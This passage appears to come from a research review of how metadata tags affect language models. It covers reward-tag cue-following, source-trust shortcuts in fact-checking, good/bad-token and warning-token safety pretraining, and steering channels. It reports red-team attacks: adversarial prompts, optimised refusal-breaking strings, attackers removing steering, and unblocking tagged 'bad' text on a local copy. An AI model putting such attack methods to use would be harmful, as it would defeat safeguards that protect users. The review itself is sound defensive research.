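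Replacing technical language with everyday language did weaken belief on some tests, so writing style seems to have mattered more than the name attached to the text. Slocum and colleagues hesitate to say what caused the drop, because that revision changed more of the text and often made the documents more generic. Stating the false fact clearly and consistently mattered much more than any sign of credibility.

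The test could have missed a real effect. In each version, the model was trained on thousands of documents that all supported the same claim, which may have been enough for it to accept the claim regardless of who wrote them. A source's reputation might matter more for a fact that appears once or twice, or when two sources disagree, as they did in the experiments with newspapers.

Finished models also show little sign of generally trusting reliable sources more. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that how much models revised their answers had a correlation of only 0.03 with the source's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity. *Whose Facts Win?* (Schuster, Gautam and Markert, 2026) did find that, among claims in a prompt, models prefer those from governments and newspapers to those from individuals and social media, but repeating the less credible claim could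 reverse the preference.

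## Does a model follow the tag instead of judging the text?

A model can rely on a tag so heavily that it stops using the text. Models pretrained on artificial strings with tags became worse at telling which rules had produced a short untagged string. After fine-tuning on quiz questions with a tag on every right answer, models chose a wrong answer almost every time the tag was moved to it. In both cases, an ordinary test without tags could miss the problem.

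### Strings with their grammar named in front

Higuchi and colleagues generated text with a program so that they would know its exact origin. Each string starts as a single symbol. A rule replaces that symbol with two or three others, further rules replace each of those, and the string is finished after five rounds. Each round has two sets of rules, and the program picks one at random for each string, which gives 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. The tag records the five choices as digits, such as 0 1 1 0 1.

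Such a string contains nothing true or false, so the experiment tests whether a model can recognise a kind of text. The model must do this before it can apply anything it has learned about that kind.

The researchers trained small models with the first digit of the tag, the first three, or all five, and replaced any remaining digits with blank tokens. Half of the training strings had a tag, and the other half had five blanks, so the models also learned from untagged strings. They trained a comparison model with five blanks on every string.

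On untagged strings, all the models predicted the next symbol equally well. At position 5, for example, the average penalty was 0.8866 for the model trained with full tags and 0.8867 for the model trained without tags. Tags lowered the penalty substantially, but only when they were also present at test time.

The models did differ in how well linear probes could read the choice of grammar rules from their internal activations. After only five symbols, the probes did about as well as guessing on models trained with three or five digits, but notably better on the untagged model. The gap had largely closed by 50 or 100 symbols.

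The researchers also had each model complete a string from its opening symbols. They counted the result as grammatical if some combination of the rules could have produced it:

| Digits of the tag in training | 1 symbol given | 5 symbols | 10 symbols | 25 symbols | 50 symbols |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.00 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
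| 5 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.82 |

When the prompt was five symbols long, the model trained with full tags never produced a grammatical string, while the untagged model did so four times in five. At 25 symbols, the two performed equally well. The models trained with partial tags ended slightly ahead of the untagged one, so tags helped somewhat once the prompt was long enough.

### Why short prompts cause trouble

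Higuchi and colleagues explain this by treating an untagged prediction as an average over the possible grammars, like the average over sources on the web. The model has to recognise which grammar a prompt came from and predict how that grammar would continue it. A model trained without tags learns to do both from every string. A tag reveals the grammar, so a model learns only how to continue the text from tagged strings. It can learn to recognise grammars only from the untagged half of the data.

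Few grammars fit a long prompt, so the model can easily recognise the right one and benefits from having learned each grammar well. When the prompt is short and many grammars fit it, a model with little practice at telling them apart does badly.

This is an interpretation, and it leaves one result unexplained. If the model trained with full tags can't identify the grammar after five symbols, it should also predict the next symbol worse, yet its penalty on that prediction was the same as the untagged model's. A single wrong symbol makes a whole string ungrammatical, so generation can reveal errors that barely change an average, but this seems unlikely to fully explain a fall from 0.81 to 0.00.

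On real web text, by contrast, Fan and colleagues could recover a document's topic more easily from models trained with tags, even when the tag was empty at test time. But a web page usually contains far more context than five symbols, so this result may correspond to the right-hand side of the table. That would also fit the earlier finding that web addresses improve test scores only with longer prompts. If the grammars are a fair guide, a model trained on tags is most likely to misjudge what kind of text to write when it gets a short question without a tag.

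### A tag that always marks the right answer

The grammar models did badly when the tag was missing. A tag can also be present but misleading, and Jia and Wu (2026) tested this case in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*. They fine-tuned three open models on 8,000 multiple-choice questions from CommonsenseQA. Every right option carried the tag "Reward: 5" and every wrong one "Reward: 0". The models were always trained to give the correct answer.

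A model can get such a question right by solving it or by picking the option tagged 5, and both methods work on every training example. Jia and Wu separated the two methods by moving the 5 to a randomly chosen wrong option and changing nothing else. Cue-following means choosing an answer because a tag marks it, even when the answer is wrong.

| Test | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
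| Chose the wrong option marked "Reward: 5" | 97.0% | 100% | 100% |
| The same, with "Florp" in place of "Reward" in training and test | 99.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Control trained without tags, "Reward: 5" on a wrong option | 16.4% | 12.7% | 12.3% |
| Correct answers when no option had a tag | 78% | 78% | 72% |

The last row averages models trained with four different tag words. Its scores are only 1.7 to 8.3 points below the controls, so the three models would look fairly competent in an evaluation without tags.

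The tag often overrode a correct answer that the model would otherwise have given. Jia and Wu compared the scores that each model gave to the option letters with and without the tag. For 79% of questions, Qwen3 scored the right option highest without the tag and the marked wrong option highest with it. For Gemma, the figure was 81%.

"Florp" means nothing, so the habit of following the tag can't depend on a word that sounds like approval. The correlation in the training data was enough to teach it, just as random strings worked as well as real web domains for Gao and colleagues. The wording still affected how often the model followed a tag at test time. The Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" followed "points" on 96.0% of questions, "Florp" on 80.7%, "Temperature" on 54.7% and "Cost" on 23.3%. Gemma followed "temperature" on 95.3% of questions in a separate test, so this order isn't universal.

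Jia and Wu also put the 5 on a random option. The models chose the tagged option on at least 99% of questions, and their accuracy fell to between 22% and 26%, about as often as the tag was on the right answer. When every option carried a 5, Qwen3 and Llama again answered most questions correctly (80% and 74%). Gemma scored only 37%, compared with 84% for its control, apparently because it had come to depend on a tag that singled out one option.

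### How reliable the tag has to be

In those experiments the tag was never wrong during training. Jia and Wu next varied its reliability, using a multiple-choice version of GSM8K, a set of arithmetic word problems. The tag marked the right option with probability p and a random wrong option otherwise. They still trained the model to give the correct answer every time.

Cue-following rose steeply with reliability. It reached the midpoint of its rise when the tag was right between about 86% and 94% of the time, depending on the model. A simple calculation suggests why the change comes so late. Suppose that a model, on its own, gives the right option a probability of a and spreads the rest evenly over the wrong ones. If the tag marks a wrong option, Bayes' rule gives these odds:

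right option : marked wrong option = a · (1 − p) : (1 − a) · p

The marked option wins whenever the tag's reliability, p, is greater than the model's accuracy, a. If the model is right 85% of the time and the tag is 50% reliable, the right option stays ahead by nearly 6 to 1. At a tag reliability of 95%, the marked option leads by more than 3 to 1. At 100%, the text has no influence, however easy the question.

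The models trained with a 50% reliable tag solved 81% to 87% of the problems when no tag was present, so the observed midpoints are close to what the rule predicts or slightly above. This doesn't prove that the models weigh evidence in this way, but it suggests that following the tag is close to what training rewards, and that the damage comes later, when the tag is less accurate than it was in training. Jia and Wu suggest another possible cause, that following the tag is easier to learn than solving the problem, but they did not measure the complexity of either rule. Krasheninnikov and colleagues saw something similar with aliases, where a tag that was right 95% of the time outweighed contrary training answers.

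The calculation can't explain the arithmetic results. Models trained with more reliable tags did worse even on problems that had no tag. Gemma solved 80.8% of untagged problems after training with a 90% reliable tag, 71.2% at 95% and 60.8% at 98%. With a perfectly reliable tag, the three models solved only 32% to 41%. In this case, a test without tags would have shown that something was wrong.

Accuracy without the tag fell less on common-sense and science questions than on arithmetic. On ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions, raising the tag's reliability from 50% to 100% increased Qwen3's cue-following from 5.3% to 94.6%, but its accuracy without the tag fell only from 91.0% to 86.0%. Jia and Wu used a different format and training recipe for arithmetic, so they can't tell which difference caused the loss there.

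### Quality labels, warnings and a competing tag

Jia and Wu found that a Qwen3 model trained on "Reward" labels also followed other kinds of labels. They put the high value on a wrong option each time, and the model followed "Quality: High" on 80.0% of questions, a made-up reward-model score on 86.0%, a star rating on 91.3% and a score out of ten on 97.7%. Training a model on one kind of label may therefore also make it follow other labels that someone else adds later. These results come from a single training run, and none of the labels came from a real data pipeline.

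A surface feature of the text can act as a tag without looking like a label. Jia and Wu trained another Qwen3 model on questions in which the right option came with a short extra description. When they moved the description to a wrong option, the model chose that option 99.8% of the time, compared with 5.6% for the control.

Telling the models to ignore the tag hardly helped. Qwen3 still followed it on 97.0% of questions and Gemma on 100%. The instruction raised Qwen3's correct answers from 4 to 9 out of 300, while its control got 234 right under the same instruction. Jia and Wu tried only one phrasing of the instruction. They also trained models with the instruction in every example, and those models still followed the tag more than 99% of the time. This is less surprising, because the tag still marked the right answer throughout training, so nothing discouraged the models from using it.

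Another tag usually did override the reward tag. Jia and Wu put "Correct answer" on the right option and the reward tag on a different one. Qwen3 followed the reward tag on only 13.8% of questions, and Llama chose the option marked correct on 96.9%. The models could still answer by reading a label, so this is not evidence that they prefer the truth. In an earlier run, the reward tag prevailed 78.6% of the time, but Jia and Wu could not reproduce that result and withdrew it.

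### Cue-following without tagged training

Models may have some of this tendency before any training on tags. Jia and Wu fine-tuned one Qwen3 model only on Alpaca, a general collection of instructions and responses with no reward tags. It followed a misplaced "Reward: 5" on 59.7% of questions, far more often than the controls trained on untagged quiz questions. Training on untagged quiz questions may suppress a habit the model already has, in which case tagged training partly removes the suppression. Jia and Wu did not measure how often the original models follow the tag in their written answers, which could settle this.

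Finished models from large developers also follow such cues. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers*, Ravikiran and Vohra (2026) asked four models multiple-choice questions in five languages, then repeated the questions and added that a subject expert had chosen a particular wrong option. GPT-5.4 switched to the expert's option on 17.0% of the questions it had first answered correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3-32B each on 37.0%, and Gemma-4-31B on 66.0%. The models had to answer without reasoning first, which may have made them easier to sway.

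Deferring to an expert can be sensible, so a better test than whether a model switches its answer is whether its switching depends on how reliable the source is. Ravikiran and Vohra attributed the wrong answer to a source that was correct 20%, 50% or 90% of the time. Gemma's switching rate rose from 1.3% to 8.8% to 58.6% as the source's accuracy increased, while Qwen3-32B switched on 26% to 28% of questions at all three levels.

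Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, compared models with an exact standard. They measured log-odds, which for a probability P is ln(P / (1 − P)). On a question with four options, learning that a source with accuracy r recommends an option should change that option's log-odds by

ln(3r / (1 − r))

This is zero when r is 25%, because such a source does no better than chance, and negative below that. Guo and colleagues tested small reasoning models from the Qwen and Gemma families. Both raised the log-odds of the recommended option substantially even when the prompt described the source as never right. They did understand negation, and lowered an option's log-odds when told that it was not the answer. "My dog thinks the answer is" shifted the log-odds about as much as the same words about a friend.

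So a model may respond to the presence of a mark on an answer and give too little weight to how reliable the mark is. If so, teaching it that a tag is unreliable might reduce cue-following without eliminating it.

### From answers to whole documents

Jia and Wu's results don't transfer directly to pretraining. They fine-tuned on at most 8,000 examples and, in most experiments, trained only an adapter, a small set of weights added to a fixed model. Their tag also marked one answer among several, while a tag at the head of a web page applies to the whole page and can't identify the right answer to a question. No common provenance or quality tag predicts accuracy nearly as well as the tags that produced strong cue-following.

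Some of these differences matter less than they seem. When Jia and Wu trained every weight of Olmo-3, another open model, on the arithmetic problems, it still learned to follow the tag strongly, though only when the tag was more reliable than it had to be with adapters. Accuracy without the tag fell from 89.2% to 32.1% as the tag's reliability rose from 50% to 100%. The tag also didn't have to be common. When about 61 of 6,000 questions were tagged, Gemma's accuracy under a misleading tag was 47.8%, compared with 81.5% for a separate control that had seen no tags. Both findings rest on single runs.

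Source labels in automated fact-checking are a closer parallel to document tags. In *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents*, Su, Yang and Zhang (2026) gave models a claim and several passages of evidence, each labeled with its source's reliability. They then swapped the high and low labels without changing the text of the evidence. Across their test settings, the swap changed 4% to 23% of confident verdicts from Qwen3 models and 16% to 50% of those from Veri-R1, a model trained specifically to check claims. The labels had much less effect than a tag on the answer itself.

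Su and colleagues count every changed verdict as an error. They think labels should affect how confident a model is and whether it asks for more evidence, while the text should decide the verdict. They acknowledge that this is a design choice. A reader who can't check a passage has good reason to consider who published it, and most of the changes were cautious moves to or from "not enough information". But in the main setting, 13% to 40% of the changes were reversals from "supports" to "refutes" or back. For one model that Su and colleagues examined, most reversals occurred where the swap had lowered all the trusted sources together. The passages kept their relative standing, so weighing them by reliability can't justify the opposite verdict.

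Further training can strengthen this reliance even if the reward doesn't depend on the labels. When Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B by reinforcement learning to give correct verdicts, the share of confident verdicts that changed with the labels rose from 10.5% to 15.0%. In the training data, every claim with a low-reliability source was false, so the labels helped predict the correct verdict, much as "Reward: 5" had predicted the answer.

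Following a tag is sometimes the right thing to do. Mukherjee and colleagues also changed a tag while keeping the question fixed, but their tag named a country and the correct answer depended on the country, so a model had to use the tag to get it.

### Auditing a model by moving its tags

Most studies of metadata conditioning remove the tags before testing, often after a cooldown. Their results show how well a model works without tags, but not how it responds to a tag in a prompt. Anyone can type a tag into a prompt if the tag is made of ordinary text.

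Jia and Wu propose an audit that covers both cases. The auditor lists every label the model can see, such as scores, ratings and source names, then changes one at a time, keeping the question and correct answer the same. A model trained without the label serves as a control. *Metadata Predictability Is Not Evidence Dependence* (2026) adds the reverse test, which keeps the question and replaces the evidence. In that paper, a system was just as accurate on a deliberately constructed benchmark when it received the wrong evidence. Checking the metadata alone could miss this fault.

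| Change | Result that signals a problem |
|---|---|
| Remove the tag | Accuracy falls well below the control's |
| Move the tag to a wrong answer | The model chooses that answer more often than the control does |
| Put the same tag on every answer | Accuracy falls, so the model needs a tag to single one out |
| Swap the tags of two passages | The verdict reverses although the text is the same |
| Keep the question and replace the evidence | The answer stays the same |

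An auditor could show a pretrained model the same passage under the web addresses of an encyclopaedia, a forum and an invented site, and ask each time what the passage establishes. If the tag should affect the answer, the auditor needs pairs of questions with a known answer for each tag. Mukherjee and colleagues suggest extending their test to publication dates, so that "Who is the president?" has a different right answer for each year.

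When Jia and Wu compared option scores in Qwen3 and Llama before fine-tuning, the first option scored highest on almost every question, wherever the tag was. The test therefore could not have detected cue-following, so a finding of no effect does not show that the models ignored the tag.

An auditor should also test label changes that the developer didn't train against. Su and colleagues tried to reduce reliance on labels by training on each claim twice, once with the original labels and once with swapped ones, keeping the correct verdict the same. In the smaller Qwen3 model, this cut the share of changed verdicts from 8.9% to 7.8%, and it also helped when they removed the labels altogether. In the larger model it had no detectable effect. Adding a reward for consistent verdicts seemed to help further on swapped labels, but when the researchers lowered every label by one step, the model did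 worse with that reward than without it, so the less robust method would have looked better in a test that used only swaps.

The audit can cover only tags that somebody thinks to list. It would miss the extra description that Qwen3 followed on 99.8% of questions, because that description was part of the text, not a metadata field.

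## What do preference and safety tags change in what a model writes?

Tags that record a score for rudeness or harm can sharply reduce how much rude or harmful text a model writes. Using them during pretraining also seems to work better than adding them afterwards. But the experiments mostly tested properties that a program can detect from a text's wording, and none tested whether the model's statements became truer.

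### A tag on every sentence

The "good" and "bad" tokens come from *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*. If s₁ to sₙ are the sentences or lines of a document and c₁ to cₙ are their tags, training maximises the log-probability of the tags and the text together:

log p(c₁, s₁, c₂, s₂, …, cₙ, sₙ)

The tag can change from one sentence to the next, so a polite article that quotes one insult isn't tagged "bad" throughout. The researchers found that this worked much better than using a single tag for the whole document. To generate text, they started with the "good" token and set the probability of the "bad" token to zero, so the model couldn't switch to "bad" text midway.

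They wanted the model to learn from bad text without imitating it. They compared their method with ordinary pretraining and four other ways of using the same scores:

| Method | What happens to low-scoring text |
|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | The model learns to imitate it like any other text |
| Conditional training | The model learns to produce it after the "bad" token |
| Filtering | Developers discard documents with a low average score and repeat the others to fill the gap |
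| Unlikelihood training | Training lowers the probability of every token in a low-scoring segment |
| Reward-weighted regression | The model still learns to imitate it, but high-scoring segments count for more |
| Advantage-weighted regression | As above, but the weight depends on how far the score exceeds the model's own estimate of it |

### Results on toxicity, personal data and code

Each model had 124 million parameters and trained on 3.32 billion tokens, both tiny by current standards. The researchers measured toxicity with Detoxify, a classifier trained on online comments. They checked for personal data with Scrubadub, a program that looks for patterns such as email addresses and phone numbers, and for names of people, places and organisations. They scored Python code with a program that counts violations of PEP 8, the language's official style guide.

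Each trained model wrote 4,096 short samples, and the same scorer rated them. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 for the model with ordinary pretraining and 0.0011 for the model with conditional training, about thirteen times lower. The score was still falling when training ended, so more data might have lowered it further.

The tags do little harm to general ability. After further training on eight language-understanding tasks, the ordinary model averaged 72.1, the toxicity model 71.4 and the personal-data model 72.5. The conditionally trained code model solved fewer programming problems than the ordinary one. The tagged models' prose was also somewhat less varied.

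The researchers then had another language model, InstructGPT, write prompts designed to provoke bad output. It worked in ten rounds and used the most successful prompts so far as examples for the next. For toxicity and personal data, the tagged model's average score over all the prompts stayed up to ten times lower than the ordinary model's. But the scores kept rising from round to round with no clear plateau, and the single most effective prompts tell a more mixed story:

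| Property | Ordinary model's score on its worst prompt | Tagged model's score on its worst prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Toxicity | 0.96 | 0.16 |
| Personal data | 0.036 | 0.058 |
| Code style | 0.41 | 0.71 |

On personal data and code style, the worst prompt for the tagged model produced worse output than the worst prompt for the ordinary one. For personal data, the tagged model's worst prompt was a list of five email addresses, which apparently led it to continue the list despite the "good" token in front. The code figures are harder to interpret because the scorer also counted violations in the prompt itself. Each of these results comes from a single prompt, so the averages are better evidence of how the models usually behave.

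### Tags from the start or tags at the end

Developers usually pretrain a model on everything and correct its behaviour afterwards. To compare this with tagging from the start, the researchers took ordinary models that had completed 50% or 90% of their training and used the scores only for the remainder. The model with tags from the start did better on all three properties. On personal data, where lower is better, it scored 0.0013, compared with 0.0018 for the best model that used the scores for the second half of its training. Models that used them only for the last tenth did worse still. On the same property, the fully tagged model took ten rounds of hostile prompts to reach the score that a model with late tags reached after one.

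The experiment doesn't quite establish the researchers' conclusion that learning good behaviour from the outset is better than learning bad behaviour and then unlearning it. All the models trained on the same total amount of text, but the one with tags from the start saw at least twice as much scored text as the others, so its advantage could come from the amount of feedback as well as the timing. The late-tagged models also had to learn two unfamiliar tokens, which temporarily made them worse.

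### What the scorers could detect

The code experiment is about style. PEP 8 covers things like spacing and line length, so a program can follow it perfectly and still give the wrong answer. An email address is recognisable from its form. Toxicity depends more on meaning, but a classifier can often detect it from a sentence alone, without any knowledge of the world.

The scorer for personal data could even discourage factual writing. A segment counted as "good" only if Scrubadub found nothing in it, and the program treats the names of places and organisations as personal data. A sentence naming Canberra as Australia's capital would therefore probably get a "bad" token, and so would a false one naming Sydney. A model could improve its score by avoiding names, and it would then also state fewer facts that could be wrong.

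The same program set the tags in training and graded the samples, which also limits what the results show. A low score shows that the model learned what the program approves of, including its mistakes. If Detoxify misses a politely worded insult, the insult gets a "good" token in training and a good grade in the test. A fairer test would use human raters, or at least a different classifier.

The paper lists falsehoods first among the undesirable things that models imitate, but the researchers never tested them. Korbak adds in the thesis that some claims are true only in a limited context. A scorer for falsehood would have to recognise those as well as plainly false claims. Developers could use such a scorer in conditional training if they had one, but the method doesn't supply the knowledge needed to judge whether a claim is true.

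### A warning inside the text

Later work applied tags to larger models and to a broader idea of harm. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on web text that other models had rated for harm from 0 to 5. They inserted a special warning token at random positions in text rated unsafe, amounting to 5% of the text's length. The token never appeared in safe text.

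The model learns to predict this token like any other, so at any point in a text it can estimate how likely a warning is to come next. A decoding method called SafeBeam uses the estimate to steer the model. It develops several possible continuations at once and repeats the following steps for every new token:

1. Extend each continuation by one token in several ways.
2. Read off the probability that the warning token would come next in each case.
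3. Discard the half with the highest probability of a warning.
4. Keep the most probable continuations from the rest.

This is a rough way of sampling from

p(x | no warning) ∝ p(x) · p(no warning | x)

which has the same form as the formula for the "good" token. The difference is that the developer doesn't put a tag in the prompt. The model supplies both factors, one from its knowledge of how text continues and the other from its learned imitation of the harm ratings.

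The warning token was one part of a larger recipe. The researchers also had a language model rewrite harmful pages so that they explained the danger, turn the worst pages into conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and write lessons in ethics. They then measured how often harmful requests succeeded. They did this after fine-tuning each model on arithmetic problems, because even harmless fine-tuning can weaken a model's refusals:

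| Pretraining text | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|
| Unaltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only the safest web text | 43.8% |
| Safest text and rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with lessons in ethics | 20.0% |
| The complete recipe, with the warning token | 8.4% |

The tag and the decoding method that relies on it thus seem to account for the last 11.6 points of the reduction. The rewritten and added texts account for a larger drop, from 38.8% to 20.0% without the tag. Before the arithmetic training, all the models refused nearly every harmful request, so the recipe mainly helped preserve that behaviour through the training.

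Maini and colleagues also tested a model that saw tags only in fine-tuning. Its success rate was about 30%, compared with about 8% for the model with tags in pretraining. They take this as evidence that a model must learn the association early. However, they describe the fine-tuning-only model as having had standard pretraining, and the 8% matches the result of the complete recipe. If the fine-tuning-only model also lacked the rewritten pages, refusals and lessons, some of the gap comes from those texts rather than from the timing of the tags.

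The researchers also tried warning tokens at 3%, 5% and 10% of a text's length, and 5% gave the lowest success rate.

Truthfulness does come up in the recipe, because the refusals cover requests for fraud, deception and disinformation. A model that learns from them may decline to write a fake news story but still get its own facts wrong. The safety tests counted only whether the model complied with harmful requests, so a harmless falsehood, such as the wrong capital of Australia, would not have counted against it.

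### When to introduce the warnings

Maini and colleagues used their safety material from the start of pretraining. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) varied the starting point. They trained models of the same size on up to 600 billion tokens and introduced the material at the beginning, after 20% of training or after 60%. Until then the models trained only on safe text, and one additional model did so throughout.

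The best time to introduce the safety material depended on how the model generated text. With SafeBeam, the base models, the instruction-tuned models and the models fine-tuned on arithmetic were safest when the material was included from the start. With ordinary decoding, starting after 20% or 60% of training usually worked best. Sam and colleagues suggest that a model may benefit from learning language and general facts before safety, while SafeBeam needs accurate predictions of the warning token, which take longer training to learn. But when an attacker added a string of characters optimised to break the model's refusals, models with SafeBeam resisted best if the safety material had started after 20% or 60%.

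Models that started later also saw less safety material, so amount and timing varied together, as they did in the comparison of early and late "good" tokens. The researchers note that more material didn't consistently make models safer, so amount can't be the whole explanation.

They also trained linear probes to tell safe from harmful web text from the models' internal activations. The probes did best on models that had seen warning tokens from the start. Higuchi and colleagues found the opposite with artificial grammars, where full tags left a model worse at recognising the grammar of a short string. The position of the tag probably explains the difference. The grammar tags came first, so the model didn't need to recognise the text itself, whereas it has to predict a warning token in the middle of a text from the words around it.

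If the same holds for accuracy, a "false" token scattered through inaccurate pages might teach a model to recognise falsehoods better than a label at the top would. None of these studies tested this, and the model could still learn to recognise only the style of inaccurate pages.

One result does concern factual knowledge:

| Start of safety material | Average of seven ability tests | TriviaQA (general knowledge) |
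|---|---|---|
| Beginning | 37.2% | 12.7% |
| After 20% | 36.7% | 10.0% |
| After 60% | 35.6% | 5.8% |
| Never (safe text only) | 36.1% | 6.0% |

The model trained with safety material from the beginning answered twice as many trivia questions as the one trained only on safe text. Its training introduced the rewritten pages along with the tags, and those pages preserve facts from harmful pages that the safe-only model never saw, so it would be a mistake to credit the tags with this result. Sam and colleagues attribute the improvement to the quality of the synthetic text.

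### Hundreds of features in a separate channel

A developer who tags pretraining data with two tokens, or with one warning, has to choose a single property to control before pretraining begins, and has to start again to control a different one. The model in the November 2026 study by Castillo and colleagues can be steered by 844 properties at once, and the researchers didn't choose them by hand.

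The researchers took the properties from another model, Google's Gemma 3, using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal activity into many features. Each feature tends to respond to a particular kind of text. From the autoencoder's 65,536 features, they used a language model to select the 16,261 that seemed consistent and meaningful. They then merged similar features into groups and kept the groups that best covered their training text.

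During pretraining, the model received a list of groups for each stretch of about 256 tokens, with some marked as present in the coming text and others as absent. A separate encoder processed the list, and the part of the network that predicts text could read the encoder's output but couldn't change it. This design addresses the problem that later words can pull a model away from a source tag in the prompt and towards another source.

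The researchers also made the text harder to predict by cutting documents at 15% of the boundaries between stretches and attaching a continuation from elsewhere. The preceding words help little in predicting such a continuation, so the list of features is more useful to the model. In their theorem, the mutual information between text and tag limits how much the tag can improve prediction, and the cuts raise that limit. In smaller models with 400 million parameters, the cuts increased the effect of full-strength steering by about 12% without affecting fluency.

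To steer the finished model towards a concept, a user supplies either examples of text with and without it or a one-sentence description. The researchers tested 100 concepts with ten ordinary requests each. A language model graded the replies from 0 to 2 for how clearly they expressed the concept, how well they addressed the request and how fluent they were. In a separate test with 50 of the concepts, another language model tried up to eight additions to the request to remove the concept without spoiling the reply:

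| Model and method of steering | Concept | Request | Fluency | Concept score left after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New 3-billion model, examples | 1.31 | 1.79 | 0.97 | 92% |
| New 3-billion model, description | 1.14 | 1.80 | 0.93 | 88% |
| Pythia-2.8B, instruction in prompt | 0.45 | 1.85 | 1.22 | 76% |
| Pythia-2.8B fine-tuned on steered replies, instruction in prompt | 1.61 | 1.95 | 1.08 | 85% |
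| Qwen2.5-3B, instruction in prompt | 1.19 | 1.97 | 1.57 | 26% |
| SmolLM3-3B, instruction in prompt | 1.21 | 1.98 | 1.45 | 19% |

An instruction in the prompt steered Qwen and SmolLM3 about as strongly as the separate channel steered the new model, and Qwen and SmolLM3 wrote more fluent replies. But steering through the channel resisted attack better. A stronger attacker, trained by reinforcement learning, removed only 2 of 37 concepts from the new model when that model was steered with examples, compared with 37 of 39 from the prompted Qwen model.

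The fine-tuned Pythia model is a more demanding comparison because it learned from the same steered conversations as the new model but had ordinary pretraining. It responded to steering more strongly than the new model did and kept most of its steering under the first attack, but the stronger attacker removed 21 of its 47 concepts. Fine-tuning can therefore make a model easy to steer, but pretraining with the channel seems to make the steering harder to undo.

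Models with about 400 million parameters gave a closer comparison, because the researchers trained both kinds with the same data and recipe. After the various attacks, the model with the channel scored between 1.25 and 1.50 for the concept, and the ordinary model scored at most 0.83. But the ordinary model was hard to steer from the start, so the attacks had little to remove.

The protection has limits. An attacker who could write directly into the new model's internal layers removed most of the steering. In normal use, the model itself chooses features for the next stretch based on the text so far, so a hostile text might influence that choice even though it can't rewrite the channel. This influence should have mattered less in the attacks, which used full steering strength, where the user's concept fixes the features for the reply.

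### Topics, not truth

The concepts that Castillo and colleagues describe are topics and kinds of wording, such as rental services, electrical circuits, mortgages and proper nouns, and none of them is accuracy. The grades would not have shown a change in accuracy either, because the grade for addressing the request measured relevance, not correctness.

In one printed sample, the researchers asked why Kobe beef is so expensive and steered the model towards loans and mortgages. At full strength, the model's answer put the beef among "high-risk, high-frequency trading assets" and compared its buyers to lenders. The answer was about both Kobe beef and finance, but it wasn't true. With weak steering, the answer wrongly gave the beef's origin as Hokkaido. Kobe beef comes from Hyōgo, the prefecture around Kobe.

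Their fine-tuning data offers a better measure of how steering can affect facts. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini write replies shaped by a given concept and told it not to change the answer when a question had only one correct answer. The same model then compared each reply with an unsteered one. Among the 341,960 replies to questions with a checkable answer, 14.6% contradicted the unsteered reply. Some of these contradictions may only reflect the usual variation between two attempts, but a concept evidently can change an answer even when the model is told not to change it.

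The researchers sensibly removed the contradictory replies before training, so the remaining examples taught the model to change its theme without changing its answers. The check compared one reply with another, so an error in both would have stayed in the data.

This design could include a feature for truth. The features come from a model that, unlike a toxicity classifier, has knowledge of its own, and models develop internal signals that separate true statements from false ones. But Haller and colleagues found that such signals weaken when the wording is unusual, and Castillo and colleagues don't report a truth feature.

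### Tagging compared with filtering

An alternative to the "good" and "bad" tokens is filtering, which deletes the bad text. Filtering came first or second on all three properties and beat conditional training on code style. But on personal data and code, it moved the model's output further from that of a capable reference model than any other method, which the researchers treat as a loss of general ability. This may be partly because filtering removed whole documents, including their good sentences, and repeated the remaining ones.

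Filtering out unsafe text can also make a model less safe. In both studies of safety material, the model trained only on the safest text was more likely to comply with harmful requests than models whose training data covered harmful subjects in some form. Maini and colleagues think a model that has never seen unsafe text doesn't learn how to respond to it.

Tagging keeps bad text in the training data, and the model learns from it. A model trained with "good" and "bad" tokens learns to write both kinds of text, and the developer blocks the "bad" token only during generation. Anyone who runs their own copy can remove the block and use the tag to request the bad text. For dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a weapon, deleting the text is therefore safer in this respect than tagging it.

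The choice is less clear for falsehoods. A model that has never read that magnets cure back pain is less likely to repeat the claim, but it may also be less able to recognise and correct it. If the developer keeps the claim and tags it as false, the model can learn both the claim and that it is false, but it may also become somewhat more likely to repeat it as true. In the experiment with aliases for famous people, definitions from the unreliable source still made the model's answers slightly worse.

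## Does naming a trusted source in the prompt make answers truer?

Naming a source in the prompt changes how a model writes much more than how often it is right. In models pretrained with web addresses, a well-chosen address in the prompt raises test scores slightly. In ordinary models, phrases such as "according to Wikipedia" have small and uneven effects on accuracy. When a prompt attributes a false claim to a respected source, models tend to become less accurate, even on questions they otherwise answer correctly.

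### Addresses for imaginary quiz sites

Gao and colleagues tried conditional inference on the model they had pretrained with web domains. For each of their ten tests they devised a suitable address, such as www.factquizmaster.com for OpenBookQA and www.factcheckfun.com for TruthfulQA, and put it in front of the questions. They did not try out alternatives, so they had not tuned the addresses to the tests. They also gave the same addresses to the model trained without tags. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

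| Test | Untagged model, no address | Untagged model, address | Tagged model, no address | Tagged model, address |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 36.1 | 36.1 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| ARC-Easy | 75.1 | 73.8 | 75.7 | 74.2 |
| OpenBookQA | 46.0 | 46.2 | 51.2 | 51.6 |
| CommonsenseQA | 64.8 | 66.1 | 63.8 | 65.2 |
| TruthfulQA | 35.2 | 37.1 | 38.5 | 40.1 |
| Average of all ten | 55.7 | 55.8 | 56.7 | 57.2 |

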